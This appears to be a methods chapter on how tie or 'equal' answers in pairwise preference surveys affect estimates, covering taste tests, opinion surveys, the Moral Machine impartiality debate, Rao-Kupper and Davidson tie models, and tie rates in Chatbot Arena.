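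This correction applies to the group and can't show which individuals invented a preference. Removing everyone who failed the identical-pair test can discard most of the sample, and the people who remain may differ from the rest in their tastes. Putting the identical samples in the same test as a different one can also change people's answers. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, gave 256 consumers sets of three orange juices, two identical and one almost indistinguishable from them. People tended to prefer the matching samples to the odd one out.

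The rates from food tests don't apply to the agency's survey, because survey respondents can read that two tools have the same accuracy and the same gap, while tasters can't be certain that two chips taste the same.

### Offering a middle answer

Many people who would otherwise take a side choose a middle answer when an opinion survey offers one. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested this in U.S. national surveys during the 1970s and reported the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Their split-sample experiments randomly assigned people to different versions of a question. One version might ask whether divorce should be easier or harder to obtain, while the other might add the option of leaving the law as it was. People who heard the first version could still volunteer the middle answer, but few did. Offering it explicitly usually raised its share by 10 to 20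 percentage points, and the people who switched to it tended to feel less strongly about the issue.

It isn't obvious which version is more accurate. Some people who are content with the current law may choose a side because they assume they have to, while others who lean slightly towards easier divorce may choose the middle because it is offered. Schuman and Presser's experiments show how many people change their answers, but not why.

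In *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (2014), Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith asked respondents who had answered "neither agree nor disagree" whether they had a neutral opinion or no opinion. The large majority said they had no opinion. Sturgis and colleagues call these answers "face-saving don't knows", because the midpoint lets people avoid admitting that they haven't thought about the subject. Moving these answers to the "don't know" category changed both the overall results and the estimated relationships between opinions and other characteristics.

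This is strong evidence about agreement scales but weaker about trade-off comparisons. Someone who has never thought about nuclear policy has little to go on when asked whether they agree with a statement about it, while the agency's respondents are given four figures. But a person who doesn't understand what a gap between groups means might choose "equal" rather than admit it. A separate "don't know" button would help only if people were willing to use it, and the follow-up question worked because it came after they had already answered.

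People avoid the middle answer in taste tests but use it freely in opinion surveys. In both cases, they seem to choose the answer that reflects better on them. A taster has just tasted the samples and probably feels able to report on them, so "no preference" can seem like a failure to pay attention. A survey respondent may feel that a neutral answer shows balance, while "don't know" shows ignorance.

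### Judges who disagree about what counts as a tie

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, compared judgments of the same pairs of web pages with and without an equal option. Online workers saw a search query and two pages, and judged which page was more relevant. The study used 12 queries with 66 pairs each, and at least three workers judged every pair. Workers had to pick a page in one version but could also answer "Document A and B are equivalent" in the other, which they did in 39% of cases.

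Agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, fell from 0.498 to 0.253 when they could call the pages equal. Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. To find the source of the disagreement, Hui and Berberich merged "A is better" with "B is better", leaving only the distinction between a tie and a preference. Agreement then dropped to 0.073. Workers often agreed about which page was better but hardly at all about whether the difference was big enough to mention.

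The ties were also often inconsistent with each other. If A is exactly as good as B, and B as good as C, then A must be as good as C. But in groups of three pages where the combined answers included at least two ties, the third pair was also a tie in only 32% of cases. This would make sense if "equivalent" often meant "too close to call", because two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. Different workers judged the three pairs, so some of the inconsistencies could also come from their different standards.

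Little evidence suggests that workers used the equal option to save time. After reading the pages, they took an average of 2.07 seconds to answer when the option was available and 1.79 seconds when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. Total time was also similar. Hui and Berberich think the extra option makes the task harder because a judge has to decide whether the difference is large enough before deciding which page is better.

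They conclude that forced choices are of better quality, but their evidence allows a different reading. They compared the workers' answers with trained judges' relevance grades. For pairs that the judges had graded differently, the workers' combined answers were as follows.

| | Same page as trained judges | Equal | Opposite page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judges favoured B, no equal option | 83.0% | – | 17.0% |
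| Trained judges favoured B, equal option | 62.8% | 30.9% | 6.3% |
| Trained judges favoured A, no equal option | 79.6% | – | 20.4% |
| Trained judges favoured A, equal option | 60.5% | 32.0% | 7.6% |

When workers could answer "equal," they contradicted the trained judges less than half as often. Among the answers that picked a page, about 91% and 89% matched the judges, compared with 83% and 80% under forced choice. Some of this improvement is unsurprising because workers could skip the hardest pairs, but it means an answer is more trustworthy when the person could have declined to choose.

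The claim that forced choice is better depends on how one scores the 27% of pairs to which the trained judges had given the same grade. Workers who have to pick a page can never match a tie, so Hui and Berberich assumed that half of the forced answers to these pairs were correct. This raised the overall agreement between forced answers and the judges' grades from about 59% to 74%, compared with 61% when workers could answer "equal". The assumption is fair if the pages differ in ways that the judges' three grades were too coarse to record, but if the pages really are equally relevant, neither forced answer is correct. Forced choice suits a search company that wants a complete ranking of pages, but it is a poor way to find out which pages people can't tell apart.

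Experiments with consumer goods support the idea that people answer more consistently when they can decline. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compared forced and unforced choices between real goods and found that people's active choices were generally more consistent when they could defer. Gerasimou's later study with gift cards found the same difference, even though all participants could select several options.

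### Whether the remaining answers keep their balance

Dropping the ties gives the same result as a forced choice only if the equal option takes answers from both tools in proportion. Suppose a forced choice between the two tools splits 60/40, and 30% of respondents would choose an equal option if they had one. The trade-off weight then depends on which tool those respondents would have picked in the forced choice. The last column again fixes sensitivity to accuracy at 0.2 per point.

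| Where the ties come from | Tool 1 | Equal | Tool 2 | Tool 1's share without ties | One point of accuracy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools in proportion | 42% | 30% | 28% | 60% | about 4 points of gap |
| Both tools equally | 45% | 30% | 25% | 64% | about 7.5 points of gap |
| Mostly tool 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% | 50% | 2 points of gap |

Reassuringly, in most of Schuman and Presser's experiments the middle answer drew from both sides, and the balance between the remaining answers stayed roughly the same. The almost even split between the two pages in Hui and Berberich's study (51% and 49% under forced choice, 30% and 31% with the equal option) is not evidence on this question, because the researchers had randomly decided which page would be A.

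In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson compared choices in which people had to pick a product with choices in which they could also pick none. When people could pick none, products that were average in every respect lost relative share, and so did compromises between two extremes. Their explanation is that people who are unsure what they want tend to pick a safe middle product when they have to pick something, but many of them pick none when they can.

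Someone may walk away from a purchase because neither option is good enough, which is different from calling the two equal. But the mechanism could apply to the agency's survey if the agency added a tool with 88% accuracy and a 6-point gap. Undecided people might pick this tool under forced choice, and the agency would wrongly conclude that the public wants a compromise. With only two tools, there is no compromise to pick, so undecided people would need another reason to favour one, such as its being easier to defend.

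*Indecision Modeling* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 could choose to flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient. Neither dropping the coin flips nor counting each one as half a vote for each patient reproduced the proportions from the forced-choice group. People who would have flipped a coin evidently don't choose at random when they have to pick someone. The groups were small, and life-and-death questions may be unusual, but an analyst who wants to drop or split ties should first check that doing so doesn't distort the results.

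Forcing a choice can lead to a worse decision even if everyone answers carefully. Gerasimou gives the example of three neighbours deciding between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If everyone has to name one project, Basel and Cora may both name the playground, which wins two votes to one. Anna is worse off than she would have been with the trees, and nobody is better off. If people can name both projects, the trees get three votes and the playground gets two.

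## The "treat them equally" option in life-and-death choices

Someone who has to say whether a self-driving car should hit a man or a woman may think that gender should not affect the decision. Refusing to let a particular feature influence a decision is called impartiality. An online game that collected about 40 million answers about crashes used only forced choices, which give impartial people no way to express their view.

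### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported the answers to a game they launched in June 2016. Each screen showed two drawings of a car whose brakes had failed. The car stayed on course and killed one group in one drawing, and swerved and killed a different group in the other. Users were asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on the outcome they preferred. They could open a written description of each outcome, but there was no third answer. People from 233 countries and territories played, but they chose to take part, so they did not necessarily resemble the populations of those places.

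The drawings varied nine features. Six were the potential victims' species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the first six features and one completely random. In a gender dilemma, every man on one side had a female counterpart on the other, so an elderly man was matched with an elderly woman. The software randomised the other three features and which drawing appeared on the left.

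Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to work out how much each feature mattered. This method takes choices between options that differ in several features at once and estimates the effect of each feature separately. It works because the features vary independently of each other. Women are in the car's path as often as men are, for example, so if users spare women more often, the car's path can't be the reason. If users spare the women in a share $p$ of gender dilemmas, they spare the men in the remaining $1-p$, and the effect of gender is the difference:

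$$p-(1-p) = 2p-1.$$

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists an effect of 0.12 for gender, which means that users spared the women in 56% of dilemmas. The effect was 0.35 for social status, 0.49 for age and 0.51 for the number of people, so users spared the higher-status group about 68% of the time, the younger group about 75% and the larger group about 76%.

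These effects depend on which dilemmas are included as well as on how much people care. To measure the effect of gender, the main analysis used only dilemmas with men on one side and women on the other. In the supplement to their article, Awad and colleagues expect that the effect would halve if dilemmas with the same kind of people on both sides were given equal weight, even though nobody's views would have changed.

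The preference for sparing the young appeared to conflict with official guidance from a German ethics commission, which proposed in 2017 that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who followed this rule would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed a child. But the game gave users no way to say they agreed with the commission.

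### Adding a third answer

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) offered some participants an equal-treatment option. Study 1 asked, without the drawings, how cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each feature. Its samples from the United States and the United Kingdom roughly matched each population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two formats. In one, 1,129 people faced a forced choice, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. In the other, 1,223 people could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally.

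87.7% of participants saved the women when they had to choose between the two groups, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was a third option. The table adds two features from Bigman and Gray's supplementary data, along with the shares implied by the Moral Machine's effects.

| | Moral Machine | Study 1, forced choice | Study 1, third answer available | Chose equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
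| Save women | 56% | 87.7% | at most 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Save the young | about 75% | 96.1% | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Save more people | about 76% | 99.6% | 60.0% | 39.7% |

Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference between the two groups to who was in them. Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed an attention check, and one check asked whether equal treatment had been among the answers. But that many exclusions can't explain why support for saving women fell from 87.7% to 2.1% or less.

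Bigman and Gray say that their forced-choice results closely match the Moral Machine's. The majority preferred to save the same group in both, but that majority was much larger in Study 1, probably because gender was the only difference between the options there, so even a slight preference could decide the answer. In the Moral Machine, a user who slightly preferred to save women might still have spared the men because they were crossing legally or because the car would have had to swerve to hit them.

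### How 88% and 98% can both be true

If 98 out of 100 people think a car should ignore gender and 2 think it should save women, 98 will choose equal treatment when it is available as a third answer.

Now suppose the same people face a forced choice. The 2 still save the women, but the other 98 must pick a gender even though they reject gender as a criterion. If they picked at random, about 49 would save the women, for a total of about 51. If instead 86 lean slightly towards women, perhaps because they remember the phrase "women and children first", and 12 lean slightly towards men, the total is 88. Nobody has changed their mind between the two question formats, and each result is an accurate answer to the question asked.

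A forced choice shows how many people lean each way but not how strongly. The logit formula would still turn the 88/12 split into a difference of about two units of value. In the agency's survey, with sensitivity to accuracy fixed at 0.2 per point, that is equivalent to about ten points of accuracy. The formula assumes that random variation often outweighs a small difference in value, so a lopsided split implies a large difference. This assumption fails if almost everyone has the same slight lean and nothing else to go on.

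Bigman and Gray use race to show why this matters. If the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims, the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

The 98 people in the example are impartial about gender but not indifferent between the two outcomes. Someone can have a preference and still refuse to act on it, like an examiner who hopes her nephew will pass but marks the papers without looking at the names.

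The small-improvement test from the previous section can separate the two attitudes when a feature comes in degrees. Suppose one respondent is indifferent between saving a 45-year-old doctor and a 40-year-old clerk because she thinks the doctor's usefulness exactly balances the clerk's youth. If the clerk were 35, she would save the clerk. A respondent who rejects both age and occupation as criteria would still answer "equally". If both respondents want to save as many lives as possible, adding a second person to one side would decide the choice for each of them. The impartial respondent's answer therefore depends only on the features she accepts as criteria.

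Gender can't be varied by degrees in this way, but the forced choices still provide some evidence. Even if everyone who didn't choose equal treatment wanted to save women, they would account for only about 2 of the 88 points. Most of the rest must come from people who would have chosen equal treatment if they could. If those people were indifferent, they would have no reason to favour women so heavily. They could still have done so, because an indifferent person loses nothing by saving the women every time. But the simpler explanation is that many of them lean towards saving women and don't want a car to act on that.

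Another possibility is that some people do want cars to favour women but chose equal treatment because it sounded better. The two percentages can't rule this out, and the wording of the third answer makes it a serious concern.

### Equal treatment without the word "kill"

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not in the third. The first two described a trade-off, while the third sounded entirely positive. They suggested that the third answer could just as validly have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which few respondents would find attractive.

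Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In Study 2, with 843 American participants, the third answer was for the car to decide who to save and who to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still chose it when the people differed in gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or status (84.7%), as did 61.1% when they differed in age. The main exception was when only some were crossing legally, and 53.1% preferred to spare those people.

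Awad and colleagues compared the two studies and found that equal answers had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They plausibly attribute this to the new wording, but the participants had changed too. Study 1 used balanced samples from two countries, while Study 2 recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to one wording or the other, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the wording. The fall was only about 5 points for gender, so the difference in wording can't explain most of the support for ignoring gender.

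"Equally" also seems to have been ambiguous in the question about numbers. In Study 1, 39.7% wanted the car to treat the larger and smaller groups equally, compared with 17.9% in Study 2. Some of these people may have meant that both groups should have the same chance of survival. Others may have meant that every life counts the same, which is a common reason for instead saving the larger group.

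Awad and colleagues also argue that the Moral Machine did allow users to be impartial. Every dilemma involved at least two features, so users who thought age shouldn't matter could have ignored it and chosen based on another feature. If millions had done so, they say, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results.

It would have disappeared only if nearly everyone had done so. Suppose a share $s$ of users ignore age and decide by features that the software has randomised, so they spare the younger group half the time. If everyone else always spares the younger group, the effect of age is

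$$\left(\frac{s}{2} + 1 - s\right) - \frac{s}{2} = 1-s.$$

The game would then produce an effect of 0.49 for age if 51% of users ignored age completely, and an effect of 0.12 for gender if 88% ignored gender. The same effects could also come from a population in which everyone leans slightly towards the young or towards women. Each session includes only two dilemmas about each of these features, which is too few to show whether a user ignores the feature or leans one way. The Moral Machine's results are therefore compatible with widespread impartiality about gender, and with impartiality about age among up to half of its users.

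The 993 participants in Bigman and Gray's Study 3 judged whole cars instead of single features. They chose which of two kinds of self-driving car should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on the situation, for example by saving more people or by staying on course. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first. This question avoids the vague word "equally", because both cars have rules to follow. But it still forced a choice between two packages. Someone who wanted a car to save children but ignore gender and status had to accept all the personal features or none, so the result is little evidence of what people think about age.

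### Sliders that started from earlier choices

The Moral Machine had also asked questions that allowed for equal treatment, and Awad and colleagues published the answers in their reply. After 13 dilemmas, users who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw a slider for each of the nine features. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users moved it towards the people they wanted to save. Leaving it in the middle meant valuing both equally, but no text described the midpoint, so the wording couldn't make equality sound more or less appealing.

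More than 99% of users who saw the sliders moved at least one, which gave the researchers data from 585,531 people. Equality was the most common answer for five of the nine features: gender, fitness, social status, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving against staying on course. For the other four, answers clustered towards saving the young, humans, the larger group and people who crossed legally.

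These results would be more convincing if every slider had started in the middle. Instead, each one started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made. The estimates can't have been precise, since a session normally had only two dilemmas designed to test age. By chance alone, a quarter of the users who ignored age would have spared the younger group both times. If the estimates relied mainly on those two dilemmas, these users' sliders would have started well towards the baby.

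This starting point could influence people in several ways. Some might leave the slider alone because they didn't care enough to move it. At least one of the nine sliders was moved by only 190,862 people, about a third of the total, so most of its final positions were the researchers' estimates. Others might start from the estimate and adjust it too little. A user who dragged the age slider most of the way to the middle would still count as favouring the young. In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues suggest that users might also avoid contradicting their earlier decisions. The game randomised whether it offered the survey before or after a summary of the user's choices, so some users had already seen how their priorities compared with everyone else's.

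Awad and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the analysis for each slider with only the people who had moved it, and they found the same pattern. This check excludes everyone who left the slider alone, including people who did so because they agreed with the estimate. It still includes people who moved the slider too little.

All these influences would make the slider settings match the forced choices, so the match on age is weak evidence that people wanted age to count. The result for social status is much stronger evidence of impartiality, because users had favoured higher-status people in the dilemmas but most commonly set the slider to equality, despite the influence of its starting point. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias against lower-status victims, and that users would probably be unhappy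 if cars acted on it.

Starting the sliders in the middle for a random half of the users would have shown how much the starting point mattered.

### Why impartiality needs a second rule

A car that must hit either a man or a woman can't follow the instruction to "treat men and women equally". *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) explains the problem using the philosopher Bernard Gert's idea that a choice is impartial if certain considerations have no influence on it. A programmer who wants the car to be impartial therefore knows which considerations to exclude, but still needs a way to decide whom the car hits.

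Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. If the car follows a rule of inaction, the woman dies. If it chooses at random, each person has a 50% chance of survival. If cars alternate between the two outcomes, who dies depends on which outcome is next. All three rules ignore gender, but the woman's prospects under them are very different. Under inaction she has no chance of survival, so a respondent who takes "equally" to mean equal chances would reject that rule, although it is impartial in Gert's sense.

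The rules differ even more when one group is larger. If the car must hit either one person or three, an average of two people die when the choice is random, but only one dies when the rule is to save the most lives.

Some cases need a combination of rules. Paulo and colleagues describe a car about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, or swerve right and kill only the mother. If it does neither, both die. A random choice among the three options kills both a third of the time, for an average of 1.33 deaths. Under the rule of saving the most lives, the car should swerve, but either direction is acceptable. A programmer could apply that rule first and then have the car swerve left or right at random, so that exactly one person dies and age doesn't affect who it is.

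Earlier research had also found support for random choice. Paulo and colleagues summarise experiments that Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara published in 2021 as *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage*. People were morally outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, such as the elderly or the young, even when they did not favour that group. Cars that killed members of these groups at random caused less outrage. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer randomness to the options in a forced choice.

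Paulo and colleagues suggest instead that people accept randomness because it is impartial, not because they like leaving lives to chance. If that is right, other impartial rules should be at least as acceptable. The outrage experiments can't settle this, because people can be less angry about a random killing without wanting a car to choose at random.

### Inaction, chance or alternation

To test their interpretation, Paulo and colleagues replaced "equally" with specific rules. They asked 102 people to choose between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Each choice appeared three times, with inaction, random choice or alternation as the third answer. Under alternation, for example, the car would take turns running over the doctor and the homeless person, and the answer stated that each would be killed.

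Averaged over the three pairs of victims, respondents chose the impartial option in 76.14% of answers when it was inaction, 66.99% when it was random choice and 61.11% when it was alternation. The differences between inaction and each of the other two were statistically significant. This supports the view that people who accept randomness are often looking for impartiality. However, some of inaction's lead may come from people who think it is worse to kill by swerving than by staying on course, whoever the victims are. In the Moral Machine, the preference for staying on course had an effect of only 0.06, but it may matter more once people have decided not to consider the victims' personal features.

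The same people answered all three versions, so at least 15% of answers must have been impartial under inaction but not under alternation. In those cases, people preferred choosing a victim by gender, status or age to having cars take turns, so their impartiality evidently depended on what the car would do if it ignored those features. A researcher who had tested only alternation would have concluded that they wanted the features to count.

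How the victims differed affected people's answers even more than the rule did. Averaged over the three rules, people chose the impartial option in 89.54% of answers about gender, 73.53% about status and 41.17% about age. In the other 58.83% of answers about age, they chose to save the child. The next table compares the gender and age figures with those from Bigman and Gray's studies.

| Wording of the impartial answer | Gender | Age |
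|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally (Study 1) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Study 2) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Inaction, random choice or alternation (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.54% | 41.17% |

Support for ignoring gender barely changes with the wording, but support for ignoring age falls from a large majority to a minority. The last figure for age comes from only 102 participants and has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 20-point fall from Study 2. Paulo and colleagues suggest the wording may be responsible, because their answer options named a rule, while Bigman and Gray's left respondents to decide what equal treatment would involve. Differences between the samples could also contribute, as could asking each person nine similar questions and warning them to notice how the options differed.

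This result also gives some independent support to the results from the Moral Machine's age slider. No starting position could have influenced these 102 people, and they could choose an explicitly impartial answer, yet more than half of their answers favoured the child. Many people seem to want age to count, even when they can say that it shouldn't. The number depends heavily on whether the alternative is a vague promise of equal treatment or a specific rule for how the car will act.

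## How ties are counted and what that does to the result

Bigman and Gray could simply report how many people wanted self-driving cars to treat men and women equally. An analyst estimating a trade-off weight also has to decide what an "equal" answer implies about the value of the options. The logit formula gives probabilities only for choosing one option or the other. The analyst can drop these ties, recode them as choices, or use an extended formula that also gives the probability of a tie.

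Suppose 100 of the agency's respondents compare the two tools. Tool 1 gets 45 answers, tool 2 gets 25, and 30 people answer "equal".

### Dropping ties or turning them into votes

Dropping the ties leaves 45 votes against 25, so the estimated strength of tool 1 relative to tool 2 is 45/25 = 1.8. The 30 people who chose a tie don't affect this estimate, which would be the same if there had been 3,000 of them.

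Another common method counts each tie as half a vote for each tool. Tool 1 then has 60 votes and tool 2 has 40, for a strength of 1.5. With this method, the strength depends heavily on the number of ties, and would fall to 1.1 if there were 330 ties instead of 30. This drop is reasonable if "equal" means that the tools are equally good, but misleading if people clicked it to finish quickly. Picking a random winner for each tie gives the same result on average, with more noise.

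The analyst can also count every tie against one side. Tool 1's strength is 45/55, or 0.82, if tool 2 gets all the ties, and 75/25, or 3, if tool 1 gets them. This treatment suits a decision in which one option is the default and should be replaced only if the other beats it. *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork* (McCourt and Dewancker, 2019) describes a program that searches for a person's favourite colouring of an abstract picture. Each new colouring competes with the current favourite, which keeps its place after a tie. The two extremes also give the range of strengths tool 1 could have if everyone had to choose. That range, from 0.82 to 3, includes 1, so these answers alone don't determine which tool would win.

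The results of these ways of counting ties differ most when nearly everyone ties. In the invented example from the previous section, 98 of 100 people wanted a car to ignore gender and 2 wanted it to save women. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives saving women a strength of 51/49, or 1.04. Dropping the ties leaves two votes to none, which makes the estimated strength infinite. Neither number shows that 98 people wanted gender ignored, so the analyst should report their share separately.

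### Ties as close calls

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published a model in 1967 that treats a tie as a close call. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, set out its derivation. People perceive the difference in value between two options with some random error. They pick an option only if it seems better by more than a threshold $\alpha$, and otherwise they call the two equal. If the options have strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$, and $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, then

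$$P(1) = \frac{w_1}{w_1+\theta w_2}, \qquad P(2) = \frac{w_2}{w_2+\theta w_1},$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,w_1w_2}{(w_1+\theta w_2)(w_2+\theta w_1)}.$$

When $\theta = 1$ there are no ties and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) notes. A larger $\theta$ means more ties. McCourt and Dewancker interpret $\theta$ as a measure of how imprecisely a person can state a preference. Two options of equal strength tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$. This is about 5% at $\theta = 1.1$, the value McCourt and Dewancker used, and one third at $\theta = 2$.

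For the two tools, let $r = w_1/w_2$. Tool 1's 45% share gives $r/\theta = 45/55$, and tool 2's 25% share gives $r\theta = 75/25$. Multiplying the two equations gives $r^2 \approx 2.45$, so $r \approx 1.57$. Dividing the second by the first gives $\theta^2 \approx 3.67$, so $\theta \approx 1.91$. The fraction 45/55 is the strength ratio that came from giving all the ties to tool 2, and 75/25 is the ratio that came from giving them all to tool 1. The Rao-Kupper estimate of $r$ is the geometric mean of the two.

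In units of value, the threshold is about 0.65 and tool 1's lead is about 0.45, so a respondent who perceived the difference without error would call the tools equal. On this account, the 70 people chose one tool because random error made the difference look bigger than it was, or reversed it.

Researchers can also use thresholds to measure how strong a preference is. In Grillo and Zappalà (2026), *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, people sort options into levels and place blank cards between neighbouring levels to show how much better the upper one is. Each number of cards corresponds to a range of perceived differences, and the ranges start at zero, which leaves no range for a tie. The method averages the features of options on the same level, and the tie adds no observation of its own.

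### Ties as a separate outcome

Roger Davidson proposed a different extension of the Bradley-Terry model in 1970. It adds a third term for ties alongside the strengths of the two options:

$$P(1) = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2+\nu\sqrt{w_1w_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{w_1w_2}}{w_1+w_2+\nu\sqrt{w_1w_2}}.$$

The formula for tool 2 has $w_2$ in the numerator. The tie parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are between equal options. If $\nu = 1$, people comparing two equal options choose "equal" as often as they choose each option. As in the Rao-Kupper model, ties become rarer as the options become less equal.

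Dividing $P(1)$ by $P(2)$ cancels everything except the strengths, so $w_1/w_2 = 45/25 = 1.8$. The tie parameter is $30/\sqrt{45 \times 25}$, or about 0.89. As a check, $w_1 = 1.8$ and $w_2 = 1$ give a tie term of 1.2 and a total of 4, so the three shares are 45%, 25% and 30%.

Davidson's model always gives the same relative strength as dropping the ties when there is only one pair. When several pairs share one tie parameter, the estimates also depend on how often each pair ties. A pair with many ties is probably close in strength, so the model moves its two estimates closer together.

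### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the treatments. The last column again fixes sensitivity to accuracy at 0.2 per point.

| Treatment of the 30 ties | Strength of tool 1 | Difference in value | Standard error | One point of accuracy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.25 | about 7.5 points of gap |
| Davidson | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.25 | about 7.5 points of gap |
| Rao-Kupper | 1.57 | 0.45 | 0.19 | about 4.6 points of gap |
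| Half-votes | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.17 | about 4.1 points of gap |

Each treatment implies a different split of the 30 people had they been forced to choose. Half-votes split them 15 to 15. In the Rao-Kupper model, removing the threshold gives tool 1 a 61% share, which implies that 16 of the 30 would have chosen tool 1 and 14 tool 2. In Davidson's model, removing the tie term gives tool 1 about 64%, which implies a split of 19 to 11.

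The Rao-Kupper split is nearly even because people call the tools equal only when they perceive a small difference, and small perceived differences favour the better tool only slightly more often than the other. People who pick a side perceived a larger difference, and larger differences favour the better tool more often. If people do use a threshold, dropping the ties exaggerates tool 1's lead.

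The 100 answers can't show which model is right, because each model has two parameters, enough to reproduce the three shares exactly. Asking the question as a forced choice would help, but the models predict 61% and 64%, so it would take a few thousand respondents to tell them apart. Real people may also not fit either model. In the kidney experiment described earlier, neither dropping the coin flips nor splitting them reproduced the forced choices.

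Each difference in the table is about 2.4 times its standard error. The evidence that people prefer tool 1 is therefore equally strong under all four treatments, and only the estimated size of the preference differs.

The way an analyst treats ties may also matter less when comparing several pairs. Suppose 120 people judge a second pair, and 90 choose the first option, 10 the second and 20 "equal". The first option's strength relative to the second is 9 if the analyst drops the ties, 5 with half-votes and about 5.7 under Rao-Kupper with the same threshold as before. These strengths vary widely, but the difference in value is 3.7, 4.0 and 3.9 times the difference between the tools, respectively. Trade-off weights are ratios too, so much of the distortion can cancel out when the analyst estimates both weights from the same data. It won't cancel if people use the equal option differently for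 different pairs, for example because some of them refuse any trade-off that involves fairness.

### How half-votes shrink differences

In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) tested half-votes on simulated comparisons of image quality. They used Thurstone's model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed random errors. Their unit of distance is the quality difference at which 75% of people choose the better image.

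The simulated images were one unit apart. Observers answered "no preference" when the difference fell below a threshold, which varied around an average of 0.7 units. The researchers ran the experiment 10,000 times with this option and 10,000 times without it. Counting each "no preference" answer as half a vote for each image made the confidence intervals narrower, but it also made the estimated distances too small. This bias cancelled out the benefit of the narrower intervals.

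Half-votes also have the smallest standard error in the table above, because they pull every estimate towards zero and so shrink the differences between samples. A narrow interval around a biased estimate can easily mislead a reader who takes it as a sign of accuracy.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forced choice for experiments that use their software, which can't model ties. Their result is weaker evidence for dropping ties from a survey that has already collected them. If people report a tie whenever they perceive a difference smaller than 0.7 units, counting each tie as half a vote for each option gives an estimate of about 0.9 for a true distance of 1 unit, while dropping the ties gives about 1.4. In the worked example, if the Rao-Kupper estimate is correct, half-votes understate the difference in value by about 10%, and dropping the ties overstates it by about 31%.

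The simulation also assumes that people forced to choose can act on even a tiny perceived difference, which real respondents may not do. The researchers say that modelling ties properly also requires data from an identical-pair test. The tie rate in that test would give $\theta$ or $\nu$ without relying on the pair under study.

### Ties in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two unnamed language models and vote for the better response. The site uses these votes to rank the models publicly, so how it counts ties affects how far apart the models appear.

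Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes (votes for one model or the other). The median tie rate was 11.4%, and a tenth of the pairs exceeded 22.9%. For close pairs, where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%. Across all the pairs, the tie rate fell as the margin grew (a correlation of −0.575).

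Guo and colleagues found a much higher figure in an older release of Arena conversations, where 29.4% of the votes were ties. They pooled all the votes, so a pair of models with 1,000 votes counted ten times as much as a pair with 100. Lee's median counts each pair once and leaves out pairs with few decisive votes. Lee also notes that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes, which makes close pairs rarer in this sample. The gap may also come from how votes that both responses are bad are treated, since some analysts count them as ties. The two figures are therefore not evidence that ties have become less common.

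The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both predict fewer ties when one option is clearly better, but the fall in Lee's data looks steeper than either predicts. If evenly matched pairs tie in 21.1% of votes, a pair whose decisive votes split 82 to 18 (the median split in Lee's main results) should tie in about 15% under Rao-Kupper and 17% under Davidson, but the observed median was 11.4%. This is only a rough check, because it compares medians and treats close pairs as exactly equal.

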